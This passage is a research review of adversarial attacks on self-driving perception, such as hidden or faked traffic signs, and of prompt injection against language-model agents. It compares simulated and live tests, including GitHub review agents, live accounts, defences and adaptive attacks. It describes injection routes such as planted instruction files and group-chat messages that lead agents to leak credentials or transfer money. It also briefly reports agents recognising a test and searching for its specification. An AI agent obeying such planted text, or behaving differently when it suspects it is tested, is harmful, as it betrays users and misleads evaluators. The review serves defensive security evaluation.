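Faster cars were easier to fool because they had to react further from the sign, where it looks smaller. At 25 mph, a car using YOLO v5 could wait to react until it was about 10 metres away. The redesigned pattern hid the sign in only 4.3% of images between 10 and 15 metres and caused no violations. Reaching the 10% in the table required a further adjustment that made the pattern smoother.

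The original attack on YOLO v5 did cause violations at 35 mph when the car braked gently, in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware.AI, another driving system. It caused none with hard braking under either. A car that brakes gently must start braking 36 metres from the sign instead of 20, and this attack hid the sign in 96% of images taken from 30 to 35 metres away.

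The results for pedestrians differed from those for stop signs. With an existing attack that prints a pattern on a T-shirt, the simulated car hit the wearer in 47% of runs on average, and with the redesigned version it did so in 82%. The comparison includes no ordinary T-shirt, so some of these collisions might have happened without the pattern. Even so, the absence of stop-sign violations does not show that driving systems generally correct their detectors' mistakes.

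An attacker can also react to the car during the drive. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a vehicle in front of the victim car displays printed-style patterns on a screen and changes them in response to the car's movements to steer the car towards a chosen destination. The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 simulated routes and also worked on a small physical car.

### What random dropping leaves out

Wang and colleagues took their detection rates from real video, so their results do not depend on how realistic the simulator's images were. In the earlier experiments, rendered images had been enough to make the small car fail. Reducing each video to a rate, however, discards the order of the detector's mistakes, which the tracker depends on.

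Suppose an attack hides a sign in 60% of images. If the images are independent, the detector has a 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, chance of missing the sign in any given six consecutive images. But consecutive images show the sign from nearly the same position in nearly the same light, so misses probably come in runs. The tracker would then drop the sign more often than in the simulation, and the original attacks may be more dangerous than they appeared.

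The same simplification may make the redesigned attacks look more effective. One of them hid the sign from YOLO v5 in 93.4% of images between 20 and 25 metres, leaving detections in 6.6%. If detections were independent, the probability of four in a row would be 0.066⁴, about 1 in 50,000. If the few detections came one after another, the tracker would pick up the sign and the car could stop. Dropping detections at random may therefore have pushed the results towards extremes, with no violations for the old attacks and a 100% violation rate for some of the new ones.

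The study has other limits. Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the detector's internals, and they filmed only on sunny days. They calculated each detection rate from about 400 images or more, but a car at 30 mph crosses a 5-metre band in 0.37 seconds, enough time for about seven images at 20 a second, so one approach to a sign may differ considerably from the average. Ten runs without a violation are also compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26%.

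*RACF* (2026) describes trials that measure braking directly. The attack starts once the car has a stable detection of a stop sign and stays active while the car should be braking. The car passes only if it brakes and stops at a safe distance, so late braking counts as a failure even if the detector eventually finds the sign. The trials vary the attack's duration because the outcome depends on whether the attack outlasts the system's reaction time. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites Wang and colleagues' result as a central reason for testing attacks on moving vehicles. It also cites an attack in which patterns on the road surface made automated lane-centring systems leave their lane within a driver's reaction time.

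### Thirty combinations on commercial cars

Wang and colleagues could not say how commercial cars would respond. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which a team from the same university presented at a security conference in 2025, tested published attacks on four car models. The researchers tried 30 combinations of car and attack, three times each, at 5 mph. An attack meant to hide a sign counted as a success if the dashboard did not display the real sign, and an attack meant to fake one counted as a success if the dashboard displayed a sign that was not there.

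Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The average success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

The gap of 45 percentage points does not measure how much a whole car protects a given detector. The original papers tested research detectors, often the ones the attackers had designed their patterns for, while the commercial cars used unknown software. Poor transfer between detectors and correction by the rest of the system could both have lowered the rate. Papers on hiding attacks had also usually counted images, whereas the new test counted whole approaches to a sign.

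With only three runs per combination, the individual results are imprecise. Three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes are compatible with a rate as low as 37%. The contrast between the two groups is still clear, because the attacks in the other 28 combinations failed in all 84 runs.

When UC Irvine (2025) announced the research, it warned that stickers on signs could confuse self-driving vehicles, "causing unpredictable and possibly hazardous operations". The warning goes beyond the measurements, which covered what each car displayed and not how it drove.

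### How sign memory changes the odds

Three of the four cars kept a detected sign on display until they had driven past its position, even if the camera no longer detected it. A lorry that briefly blocks the view therefore does not remove a speed limit from the dashboard. The tracker in the 2023 study instead dropped a sign after a fixed number of images in which it did not detect the sign.

Suppose the car has n separate moments at which it could detect a sign. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed at every one of them, because a single detection puts the sign into memory. If the attack succeeds at moment i with probability pᵢ and the moments are independent, then

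P(hidden) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ.

To fake a sign, the attack has to succeed only once. It fails only if it fails at every moment, so if qᵢ is the probability that the car accepts the false sign at moment i, then

P(faked) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ).

The table compares a strong hiding attack, which has a 90% chance of succeeding at each moment, with a weak faking attack, which has a 10% chance.

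| Detection moments | Sign hidden (90% per moment) | Sign faked (10% per moment) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

Over 20 moments, the strong attack hides the sign about 12% of the time, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, while the weak attack fakes one about 88% of the time. Hiding a sign in half of all approaches requires a success rate of 96.6% at each moment, compared with only 3.4% for faking one.

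A hiding attack also fails completely against a car with sign memory if it never works during some part of the approach. The original pattern against YOLO v5 did not hide the sign in any of the images between 5 and 10 metres, so such a car would always detect the sign before passing it.

However, a car can display a sign without having time to obey it. A car at 35 mph needs at least 20 metres to stop, so if it detected a stop sign at 8 metres, it would show the sign on the dashboard but could not avoid a violation. For stopping, n should include only the moments before the car reaches its braking distance, which makes hiding a sign easier than the table suggests. In the commercial test, cars moved at 5 mph and would have needed less than a metre to stop. The test counted an attack as a failure even if the sign appeared late, but the same attack might cause a violation at higher speed.

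### When the errors are correlated

The calculation assumes that the attack's success at one moment is independent of its success at any other. At the other extreme, a shared cause such as glare could make the attack succeed at all 20 moments or at none. The strong attack would then hide the sign 90% of the time instead of 12%, and the weak one would fake a sign 10% of the time instead of 88%. For a given success rate per moment, positive correlation therefore makes hiding a sign easier and faking one harder.

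Real approaches probably lie between these extremes. Suppose a hiding attack succeeds 99% of the time at each moment on nine approaches out of ten, when the light is favorable, and only 9% of the time on the tenth. Its average per moment is still 90%, but it hides the sign for all 20 moments on 74% of approaches. A faking attack that succeeds 1% of the time at each moment on nine approaches and 91% on the tenth works at least once on 26% of approaches.

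Counting more images doesn't solve this problem, because twenty images taken within one second are nearly identical and may amount to only two or three independent observations. A better test counts complete approaches to the sign, at realistic speed and in varied light.

### Faking signs on commercial cars

The arithmetic suggests that cars with sign memory are more exposed to false signs than to hidden ones. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested false signs on two commercial cars. They used an image generator to design posters that look like logos or street art but are taken for road signs by a detector. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought such an image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign.

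The researchers drove each car past a 60-centimetre poster ten times in each scenario, with the poster either directly ahead or to the side. One car was meant to detect a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a warning about children crossing. The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs. After each run, the researchers moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, because a remembered sign would have counted as a new success.

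This rate is far higher than 6.67%, but the posters, signs and possibly the cars were different, so the increase does not measure progress. Better transfer between detectors probably explains part of it. In a digital test on eight detectors, an older faking attack succeeded in 98.6% of images on the detector it was designed for, but in no more than about 20% on any of the others. The new posters succeeded in 42% to 100%, depending on the detector. Sign memory cannot explain why an older faking attack fails on a car, because memory makes faking easier.

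Memory may also help an attack that often fails in individual images. At night, the detector mistook the poster for a stop sign in 47.8% of images. At that rate, a car that needed only one detection in five independent images would accept the false sign about 96% of the time.

The detection also has to come early enough for the car to brake. Ma and colleagues ran ten simulated approaches with each attack, and the car stopped for their poster every time but never for any of the three older designs. They attribute the difference to detection range. The car recognised their poster from much further away, while one of the older designs worked only within about 15 metres in a separate outdoor test. So a single detection can put a false sign on the dashboard but may come too late to affect the driving.

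### From the dashboard to an accident

The researchers did not measure braking in either commercial test. A car may display a speed limit without slowing down for it, and a missed stop sign does not always lead to a crash. The Drive's *Research shows how self-driving AI can be hijacked* points out that a self-driving car that misses a stop sign should still sense cross traffic and brake. This works only if the car detects the other vehicle in time.

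In cars with driver assistance, the human driver may also notice the mistake, but drivers do not always pay attention. *PaniCar* (2025) examines how flashing emergency lights can prevent a driver-assistance system from detecting a parked emergency vehicle, in a scenario where a distracted driver approaches in the dark.

Researchers can measure how commercial cars drive under controlled conditions. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) put a Tesla Model 3 and a Lincoln MKZ through traffic scenarios on a physical test track. The tests were meant to show that the procedure works on real vehicles, not to produce comprehensive results, and they did not include attacks on signs. A similar track test with printed signs would show how often a falsely displayed sign leads to unnecessary braking and how often a missed sign leads to a violation.

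### Why a low average is not evidence of safety

The commercial test found two combinations that worked in every run, but its 6.67% average could also describe 30 combinations that each work one time in 15. An attacker who knows which car is coming can choose an attack that works on it, so the relevant figure for that car is the success rate of the best attack, not the average over attacks and models. Cars of the same model with the same software probably share the weakness, so one reliable pattern could affect many vehicles.

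The published attacks were also not adapted to the commercial cars. Wang and colleagues had already shown that adaptation can matter a great deal. Patterns that caused no violations in simulation caused violations in most runs after they were redesigned around braking distance. A fair test of a car's robustness would give the attacker time to study that model of car, including how long it keeps a detected sign in memory and when it has to brake.

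## Software agents tested with imitated tools and on live systems

An agent that operates software can be tested on the real system with much less time and equipment than a fair test of a car, which requires a vehicle and a track. On GitHub, a website where programmers store code and review each other's changes, a researcher can create a project, attack the agent that reviews its code and delete everything within minutes. This makes it practical to compare simulated and real attacks case by case.

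### How text can take control of an agent

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as functions that read email, run commands or transfer money. Given a user's request, the model calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step. It repeats these steps until it determines that the task is finished. Strangers may have written much of the text it reads during the task.

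Prompt injection exploits this. In a direct injection, the attacker changes the user's request itself. In an indirect one, the attacker puts instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or, in Burbano and colleagues' tests, a printed sign.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, explain why prompt injection works. The agent's software joins the developer's rules, the user's request and all tool results into one long text. Markers show where each part begins, but the model processes every part the same way. The model is trained to follow instructions, so it may follow those in an email as if they came from the user.

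In the usual threat model, the attacker cannot alter the user's request, the developer's rules or the model, and can only write something that the agent will read. Anyone can write such text, for example by sending an email or posting a product review. The harm depends on what the agent can do. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., 2026) cites a warning by the programmer Simon Willison about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out.

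### Four kinds of test environment

A quick way to supply tools for a test is to have a second language model imitate them. ToolEmu, an early test of this kind, uses GPT-4 to imitate 311 tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in a real isolated system. However, human reviewers judged only 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu reported to be real-world risks.

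Scripted tools are ordinary functions that return stored data or change a simulated account. InjecAgent has 1,054 single-step test cases that use such tools. AgentDojo simulates whole tasks in which one action affects the next.

Testers can also run real software on an isolated machine. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Who Pays the Price?*, 2026) used a working online shop built for testing agents. The attacker could only write reviews, set ratings and edit sellers' product details, as people can in a real marketplace. The team tested two browser agents, each with two language models, and indirect injections succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs across the four combinations. Attacks that harmed the user succeeded about half the time but mostly did not disrupt the shopping task, so a user who checked only whether the agent had finished the task would probably not have noticed them.

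Testing on live services, with accounts the testers own, is the most realistic option. These tests are slower and cost money, and they are hard to repeat exactly because companies keep changing their services.

### How AgentDojo runs and scores a test

AgentDojo has four simulated environments: an office with email and a calendar, a bank, a travel agency and a team chat service. It combines 97 user tasks with various attackers' goals to produce 629 tests. Suppose the user wants the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker wants it to send money to a different account. The test runs as follows:

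1. AgentDojo creates a simulated bank with accounts, transactions and files.
2. It inserts the attacker's text at an injection point, a place in the data where outside content would normally appear, such as the body of the bill.
3. The agent receives the user's request and a list of tools.
4. The agent calls a tool to read the bill, and the tool returns the text with the injection in it.
5. The agent continues to call tools until it finishes. Each payment changes the simulated accounts.
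6. One function checks whether the agent paid the bill, and another checks whether it sent money to the attacker.

Testers usually report three figures: the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. An agent can complete the user's task and achieve the attacker's goal in the same run, for example by paying a bill and also sending money to the attacker.

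The functions check the accounts rather than the agent's messages, so an agent that only says it has sent money does not count as compromised. AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request to test whether it can carry it out, because an agent that lacks the skill may otherwise look secure. However, the checks can only detect effects that the simulator represents. If an attack relies on a file that the simulated computer doesn't have, AgentDojo will record the attack as failed even if the agent followed the injection.

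### The same 69 attacks in three simulators and on GitHub

Many software projects use an agent to review proposed changes automatically. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to Anthropic's tool for this, 2,200 that referred to OpenAI's and 1,600 that referred to Google's. The agent reads proposals from strangers while holding a secret key that gives it access to the project. The attacker in this study is an outsider who can only propose changes and write comments.

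For each live run, GitInject creates a new project on GitHub, installs a review workflow, submits the attack and waits for GitHub to run the agent. It then checks the result and deletes the project. The researchers owned every project they attacked.

They also wrote ten attack tasks and adapted them for AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. Six tasks depended on features of GitHub's real machines, such as a credential that a standard set-up step saves in a settings file. Two used routes that those machines block. The other two were controls that the simulators could represent accurately. Combining the ten tasks with five models and two kinds of job (reviewing a change and repairing a failed test) gave 100 combinations. The comparison uses the 69 that ran in all three simulators and had a matching live result. On GitHub, 14 of these attacks worked and 55 failed.

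| Method | Working attacks found | Working attacks missed | Failed attacks wrongly flagged | Failed attacks correctly called safe | Agreement with GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 10 | 8 | 47 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 14 | 0 | 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 14 | 0 | 55 | 79.7% |
| Answering "safe" every time | 0 | 14 | 0 | 55 | 79.7% |

AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 attacks that worked, a false-negative rate of 71.4%, and wrongly flagged 8 of the 55 that failed, a false-positive rate of 14.5%. Because so few attacks worked, the 95% confidence interval for the false-negative rate is wide, from 45% to 88%.

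InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed every working attack, yet their results matched those on GitHub more often than AgentDojo's did. When most attacks fail, overall agreement mainly measures how well a simulator recognises failures, and a simulator that never reports a danger recognises all of them. As the last row shows, labelling all 69 cases "safe" without running anything would be correct 55 times (79.7%).

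AgentDojo's warnings were not very informative either. It flagged 12 of the 69 attacks, and 4 of those worked. A random selection of 12 would include 2.4 working attacks on average, and at least 4 about a fifth of the time.

AgentDojo's overall attack success rate of 17% (12 of 69) was close to the true rate of 20% (14 of 69) only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. It identified fewer than a third of the attacks that worked.

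### Which missing features caused the errors

The misses occurred because the simulated command line contained no credentials to steal. In some tests, the model followed the injection and ran a command that would have revealed a live credential on GitHub, but the simulator returned an empty reply and recorded the attack as a failure. The same input and action can therefore cause harm on a live system but not in simulation, as with the robot arm that hits a real shelf because the simulated shelf is too short.

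AgentDojo reported credential leaks that could not have happened on GitHub's machines, because its simulator lacked two of their protections. The real machines hide one copy of the credential from the agent's commands and block connections to outside servers.

InjecAgent and ToolEmu raised no false alarms because they represent even fewer of the tools and predict failure almost everywhere. Yet in ToolEmu's original tests, reviewers rejected 31.2% of the failures it reported. A simulator's error rates can therefore differ greatly between sets of tasks.

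Isbarov and colleagues stress that none of the three simulators was meant to reproduce GitHub's machines. They attribute the errors to using the simulators in a new setting, not to a design flaw, and expect that adding the missing features would narrow the gap. Eight of the ten tasks relied on features or barriers that the simulators lacked, so a high error rate was likely. The 71.4% is therefore not an estimate of the share of attacks that AgentDojo misses in general.

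Rules about who may start a workflow can also decide whether an attack works. A language model suggested hiding instructions in the error message of a failing test, where an agent that repairs failed tests would read them. The attack worked in all five runs from the project owner's account. From an outsider's account, the agent never started, because the workflow first checks a field that GitHub leaves blank in that case. A simulator without this rule would report the attack as a serious weakness, even though an outsider could not carry it out.

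### Where the injection arrives

The live tests also showed that whether a model follows an instruction can depend on where the instruction appears. Many projects contain a file that tells agents how to work on the code, and the agent's software loads it as guidance from the project's owner. An outsider can include such a file in a proposed change, and in the tested workflows the agent loaded it before reviewing that change.

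Isbarov and colleagues tested nine models with attacks that tried to steal credentials or distort a code review. Three models followed at least one injection in the description of a change or in a problem report, while seven followed injections in the instruction file. In one attack, the proposed change contained a security flaw, and the instruction file contained an instruction not to comment on that kind of code. Claude found the flaw only when the file was absent.

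Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, unlike older models from the same companies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model tested, followed the instructions in both. A separate attack wastes the project owner's money by making the agent do a lot of unnecessary work. It succeeded against every model it was tried on, including Claude Opus 4.7. The attacker asks the agent only to keep working, so the model has little to refuse.

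Whether an attack works can also depend on the platform. The researchers repeated two attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, which also host code. Injections in the instruction file worked in all five runs of each attack on every platform. When the instruction to leak a credential was in the description of the change, it failed in all five runs on GitHub and GitLab but worked in all five on Hugging Face. Five failures in five runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%, but a difference between no successes and five out of five is unlikely to be due to chance.

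### An agent with live accounts

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested a wider range of attack routes. They ran OpenClaw, an agent that operates a user's computer and accounts, on a rented server with real email and chat accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. The attacker's five goals included forwarding a summary of private emails, switching off the firewall and transferring cryptocurrency. An attack counted as a success only if the injected text influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. The researchers used a language model to judge the runs and also checked records such as sent emails and transactions.

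The table gives attack success rates for five language models running the same agent.

| Location of the injection | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Linked code | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
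| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Attacks through group chat succeeded every time because OpenClaw gives messages from group members the same label as the user's own requests, while it passes emails and files to the model as tool results. The attack worked even when the attacker had no permission to message the agent privately. A simulator that presented group messages as tool results would not have tested this fault.

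The overall success rates depend heavily on the mix of cases. Of the 18 attacks that worked against Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chat. Email, local documents and online tutorials make up 150 of the 169 cases, which keeps the overall rate low. If each of the seven routes counted equally (the group-chat row combines three services), the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 would be about 50% instead of 10.7%. Neither figure estimates the risk to an ordinary user, which also depends on how often attackers use each route.

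Zhao and colleagues found real weaknesses, but they did not run the same cases in a simulator, so their results do not measure how accurately a simulator would have predicted those weaknesses.

### Do more realistic tests find more unsafe behaviour?

Li, Fung and colleagues examined 40 tests of agent safety and concluded that reported rates of unsafe behaviour are consistently higher in more realistic environments. They warn that simpler tests may give "dangerously optimistic estimates". Only 5 of the 40 tests use live services or run real tools in isolated containers.

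OpenAgentSafety, which gives agents real tools in containers, reports unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of cases, while ToolEmu, which imitates them, reports a failure rate of 23.9%. The two benchmarks used different tasks and models. OpenAgentSafety has 356 multi-turn tasks, and the 50% to 86% range covers only the tasks classed as vulnerable to unsafe behaviour. ToolEmu has 144 cases, and 23.9% is the figure for the safest agent in its original tests. The difference could come from harder tasks, different models or different ways of counting, so it would be a mistake to attribute it to realism alone.

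Other results do not follow the pattern. Attacks succeeded in 11% to 30% of cases on LivePI's live accounts, but in 42% to 69% of runs in the isolated online shop. These studies also differ in tasks and models, so the gap does not show that realism lowers the rate. GitInject made a better-controlled comparison by running the same attacks with the same models in simulated and live settings. Some attacks succeeded only in the simulator and others only in the live setting, and the total number of successes changed very little.

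It isn't always clear how realistic a test is. Li, Fung and colleagues class AgentDojo with the tests that run real tools in containers, but *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentDojo as a simulated environment.

AgentDyn is also a simulator, but its tasks are more demanding. On average, they take 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and involve more applications. Every task requires the agent to change its plan as it learns more, whereas only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do. The material the agent reads also includes helpful instructions, such as a request to log in before paying, so an agent that ignores all outside instructions will fail, even though it can do well in AgentDojo.

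However, attackers on live systems have fewer options than some simulations give them. In one AgentDojo test, the injection appears in the main text of a harmless person's website, which an outsider normally couldn't edit. AgentDyn puts its web injections in advertisements, which an outsider can buy. A simulator can therefore become more realistic by removing inputs that an attacker couldn't alter, as well as by adding missing ones.

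### Defences that stop the attack and the work

Li, Wen and colleagues used AgentDyn to test ten defences, several of which had done very well in AgentDojo. The table shows results for some of them. All were tested with GPT-4o except the retrained model, which is a version of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defence | User tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 37.8% |
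| Repeating the user's request after each tool result (prompt sandwiching) | 63% | 31.2% |
| Marking outside text as untrusted (Spotlighting) | 55% | 27.6% |
| Filtering out suspected injections (PIGuard) | 10% | 1.7% |
| Following a fixed plan (CaMeL) | 0% | 0% |
| Following a plan with checked changes (DRIFT) | 30% | 0.8% |
| Retraining the model (Meta SecAlign) | 55% | 9.0% |

CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside content, so an injection cannot change the plan. In AgentDyn, this also prevented the agent from adapting its plan to useful instructions. It completed no tasks, so its attack success rate of zero is uninformative. PIGuard had a similar problem because it often mistook helpful instructions for attacks.

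Meta SecAlign offered the best balance, but its attack success rate was 9.0%, compared with 1.9% in AgentDojo. The two tests differ in their user tasks, attackers' goals and injection points, so the increase cannot be traced to any one of these. The researchers also told agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because frequent questions had halted the work. Users asked to confirm each payment might have stopped some attacks.

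The defences in GitInject involved a similar trade-off. Nine attacks worked without any defence. Changing one setting so that the credential was not saved stopped three of them without affecting the agent's five ordinary test tasks. Also giving the agent fewer tools and removing certain text files, including the instruction files, stopped seven in total but prevented one ordinary task. Blocking automatic reviews for unknown contributors stopped the last two but prevented another ordinary task. This last defence withheld the service from those contributors rather than making the agent harder to fool.

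### Attacks that adapt

All the defence results above come from fixed attacks. AgentDyn used a standard injection that had worked against many earlier agents, and it acknowledges that its attacks are relatively weak against the latest models. An adaptive attacker would look for a way around the defence, as the adversaries retrained against KataGo did. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompt injection.

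LivePI's defence also needs to be tested against attacks designed to defeat it. It looks for suspicious text before the model reads it, then checks each tool call against a set of rules and may block the call or ask a person to approve it. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 27.2% to zero and interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls in ordinary work. But Zhao and colleagues wrote some of the rules specifically for the resources in their own test, and they did not design new attacks against the rules. They do not claim that the defence would protect other systems.

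Searching automatically for better injections can raise the success rate considerably. Hofer and colleagues adapted two search methods to AgentDojo and tested them on 80 pairs of user tasks and attackers' goals. In the more successful method, which needs no access to the agent's internals, one language model writes an injection, another scores the agent's response from 1 to 10, and the first uses the score to improve its next attempt. This method succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small public model. The other method, which used the model's gradients, succeeded 24.1% of the time.

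The search by language model succeeded against GPT-5 only about 5% of the time. Injections developed on small public models did not work on GPT-5, so an attacker probably needs to develop injections on the target itself or on a much more similar model. These experiments adapted the injections to each model but did not test them against a separate defence.

### Results from the laboratories

AI companies publish some of their own injection tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat describes the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

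If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 79% of attacks (1 − 0.822⁸) would have succeeded by the eighth attempt. The actual rate rose more slowly, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. An average over single attempts doesn't show this variation or how much an attacker gains by trying again.

Anthropic's later models did much better. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, improved on its predecessor most clearly in resisting prompt injections across coding, computer use and browsing. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on the browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model.

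Zero successes in 129 scenarios are compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, if the scenarios are independent and resemble those in use. An attacker with thousands of potential victims could profit from a much lower rate. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, so these figures are not the latest. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the Mythos 5.2 system card in November.

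The strength of the attacker matters as much as the number of scenarios. Anthropic has tested its browser extension with an adaptive attacker that tries and combines many known techniques. The company has also run a live bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses. Such tests are better evidence of robustness than a fixed list of injections, because the model may have learned to recognise common injections in training.

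### Injections outside the laboratory

Prompt injection has also contributed to at least one real compromise. On February 17, 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of the command-line program for Cline, a coding agent. Isbarov and colleagues cite the company's account as a case in which an injection led to the theft of credentials. The injection was in text that an outsider had submitted, and most of the models they tested resisted injections of this kind.

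The incident confirms that an injection can lead to a compromised software release, but it is little evidence of how often this happens. Calculating a success rate requires counting failed attempts, and a company may never notice an injection that its agent ignored. Even successful attacks are easy to miss if they leave the user's task intact, as many of those in the online shop did.

### Whether agents behave differently in tests

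An agent that recognises a test might be more careful than in ordinary use, and the test would then overstate its resistance to attacks. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes agents working on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. After processing about 30 million tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word), some began to recognise that they were being tested and searched the web for the test's specification. BrowseComp does not measure resistance to injections, so this result does not show whether agents resist attacks better when they recognise a test.

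GitInject ran the same models in simulators and on GitHub. Isbarov and colleagues attribute the differences in results to missing credentials and missing barriers. The results do not suggest that the differences arose because models recognized they were being tested, and in some of the missed attacks the model had followed the injection in the simulator too.

Familiarity with an attack can affect scores in a similar way. Li, Wen and colleagues suspect that many newer models were trained on widely used injections, including the one in their own test. Such a model could reject a familiar injection without recognising that it is being tested, and still follow a new one.

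Comparing AgentDojo with AgentDyn cannot separate these effects. All the people and organisations in AgentDojo are fictional, while AgentDyn includes some real details, such as GitHub's official email address. These details make the test look less artificial, but they also give the agent better information about which messages to trust. To measure the effect of looking artificial directly, researchers would need to give one model the same tools, task and injection in two versions that differ only in how much they look like a test, then compare the attack success rates. They would also need injections that the model had not seen in training.
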